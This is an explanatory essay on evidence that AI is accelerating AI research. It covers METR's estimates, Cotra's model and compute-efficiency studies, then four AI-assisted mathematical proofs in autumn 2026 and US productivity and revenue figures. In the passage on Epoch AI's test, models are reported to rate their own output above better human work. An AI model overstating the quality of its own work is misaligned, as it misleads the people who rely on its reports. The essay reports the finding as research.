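METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

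Anthropic's public statements had suggested a smaller speed-up. In the public version of an August report, it said that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

Doubling the pace of progress raises the growth rate, but the rate need not keep rising. If the change carried over to Epoch's index, the index would go from rising 15 points a year to rising 21 with METR's lower figure of 1.4, or about 28 with 1.9. Together with the change in 2024, that would make two increases in the growth rate within two years. American income per person has had fewer such increases since 1870, but two are still too few to fit a curve to.

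### How much faster are the researchers?

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed, arguing that if half of a researcher's work is something other than coding and more code cannot substitute for it, useful code could at most double, so most of the extra code would add little.

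METR (2026) drew the same distinction between speed and value in a survey. People who save time with AI often spend it on tasks that AI does quickly but that were not worth doing before, so they work much faster but produce only somewhat more value.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Progress in AI comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each supplies half and only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

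0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Improving methods in turn takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods is proportional to the square root of researchers' work, so a threefold gain takes nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that this gain takes four to nine times as much work, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

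The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because people judge their own speed poorly and the square root is an assumption. Using the square root implies that enough extra work can always make up for scarce computing power. Under the weak-links formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited free labour would only double progress on methods. If METR is right about the cause, either such limits are mild in AI research or AI is also making better use of the computing power.

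There is some evidence that AI models are getting better at using computing power for research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight open-ended AI research problems to Claude Opus 5.5 and to 24 human experts. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so only the choice of experiments and the conclusions differed. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each problem. Its efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that models overtook the best human attempts around the middle of 2026.

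In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts, struggled to pick out the main findings and rated their own output above better human work. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. That gap is a good reason not to treat points on the index as amounts of useful work.

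The two studies are compatible. A model can make progress on a research problem with a measurable goal by trying many well-chosen experiments, while writing a report for readers requires judgement about what matters. Much of AI research has measurable goals, so AI could speed up its own development well before it could replace an analyst. But research also involves choosing goals, and METR found that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

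Cotra warns that simply extending the acceleration leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Her calculation also gives a reason for doubt, because AI's help has to keep growing just to sustain the doubled pace. So far, models have improved quickly enough to provide that help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details.

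### Four proofs in seven weeks

In autumn 2026 AI settled four well-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

| Problem | Open since | Proof released | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | 6 October | |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | about 2009 | early November | about four weeks |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 20 November | about two weeks |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 1969 | 24 November | four days |

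The Unique Games Conjecture concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to hard optimisation problems. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that on the third day of a run, a start-up's research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers on random inputs.

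The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous of the four. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). OpenAI then proved that the fastest way to multiply two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2 (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026).

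These waits shrink even faster than those in the milestone lists. If each later wait were half the one before, starting from four days, infinitely many famous problems would have been solved by 28 November. Several, including P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture, were still open at the end of the month. A few shrinking intervals are weak evidence that the pattern will continue, even when the dates are exact and everyone agrees that the events are important.

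The cluster also has a simpler explanation than acceleration. Open problems accumulate until a new tool becomes good enough to solve them, and then many are solved at nearly the same time, even if the tool improves at a constant rate. The problems that remain are harder, so a lull could follow. A historian in 2100 might well count all four proofs as one event, as Modis did when he merged neighbouring events into a single milestone.

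A list fixed in advance avoids the recency bias of lists made afterwards. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. Grigori Perelman solved one within three years, and no other was solved for the next two decades. The Riemann hypothesis was on that list, so recency bias alone does not explain the burst. It is strong evidence that AI can now do some research that generations of mathematicians could not. The list has too few problems to show how quickly that ability is growing.

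Companies also picked these problems because they were famous. On 11 September, before any of the four proofs, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists objected to this practice in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates their point. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which a computer can check but no person could read. A 76,000-line version followed within five days, so explanations may catch up with proofs. Experts already understand the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, said that its proof introduces a completely new construction, which other mathematicians can presumably learn from. The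 medallists are still right that a count of solved problems can rise much faster than people's understanding, just as patent counts can rise faster than productivity.

The proofs will also do little for economic output in the near future. Mathematicians had long assumed the Riemann hypothesis in their work. When multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the number of steps about threefold in theory, but earlier record-breaking methods had so much fixed overhead that nobody used them.

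### The economy in the third quarter of 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is fast for a rich country, and spending on AI data centres is part of the reason. But GDP includes a data centre when a company builds it, whether or not it ever produces anything useful. If a company spends $10 billion on one, including $6 billion on imported chips, GDP rises by $4 billion at once. This growth therefore shows how much investors expect from AI.

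Output per hour of work is a better test of what AI has delivered. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026) that it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is about the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years.

AI companies' sales have grown much faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This growth looks superexponential because Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year, made up an increasing share of the total. OpenAI, the other main company, was growing three- to fourfold a year, and neither company's growth had sped up.

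That source of acceleration ends once Anthropic makes up most of the total, and the company's growth has since slowed. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, 47% more than in the quarter before. At that pace, revenue would grow less than fivefold in a year. Four quarters of revenue at that level would equal only about 0.2% of American GDP, and some of that revenue comes from customers abroad.

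Surveys show wide but shallow use. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of employees use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

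These figures are consistent with a modest gain from AI. If the 16% who use AI daily had each become 10% more productive over two years, output per hour would be 1.6% higher, adding about 0.8 percentage points to annual growth. Productivity growth of 2.1% could include such a gain if growth without AI would have been 1.3%. Nobody can observe growth without AI, but a large and growing effect should have pushed productivity growth above its recent range.

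### Lag, poor measurement or a small effect

Timing may explain the gap between AI's progress and the economy's. The acceleration METR measured began only in October 2025, partly in models that Anthropic had not released, and three quarters of businesses do not yet use AI. Businesses that use it have to redesign their work around it, and the hours they spend doing so add nothing to measured output, so measured productivity can fall at first. McKinsey's flat result is weak evidence against this explanation, because a delayed effect should be reaching more companies each year. But McKinsey's question was whether AI had any effect at all, so it would miss larger gains in companies that already had one.

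Another possibility is that the gains are real but the statistics miss them. If a law firm uses AI to write better contracts at the same price, measured output does not change. A free chatbot that answers a medical question adds nothing to GDP. But as with the price of light, the errors would have to be growing substantially for this explanation to work. Hiding one extra percentage point of growth in the United States would take about $300 billion in new unrecorded benefits every year.

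The effect may also be small. AI could speed up many tasks without making the results much more valuable, or the tasks it doesn't speed up could limit how quickly the whole job gets done. Epoch's test fits this explanation, because someone has to check and finish work that falls short of an employee's standard. METR's distinction between speed and value also fits it.

Different data would tell these explanations apart:

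| Evidence | If the cause is lag | If it is poor measurement | If the effect is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales per hour in firms that adopted AI early | Rise after a slow start | Rise little | Rise little |
| Output counted in units, such as patients treated or claims settled | Rises in the same firms | Rises faster than sales | Rises little |
| Value of finished work in randomised trials | Higher once firms reorganise | Higher already | Barely higher, even if work is faster |

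Statistical agencies could produce the first two by matching their surveys of AI use to company records. They would need to follow the same firms over time, because early adopters may have been more productive to begin with. Researchers running the trials would have to pay independent judges to value the finished work, instead of counting hours or lines of code.

The figures so far are consistent with either a delayed effect from AI or a small one, and poor measurement could explain only part of a large gap. Computing and publishing will provide the earliest test because most firms in those industries already use AI. If their output per hour has not grown clearly faster than that of other industries after a few more years of use, delay will be a much less plausible explanation.
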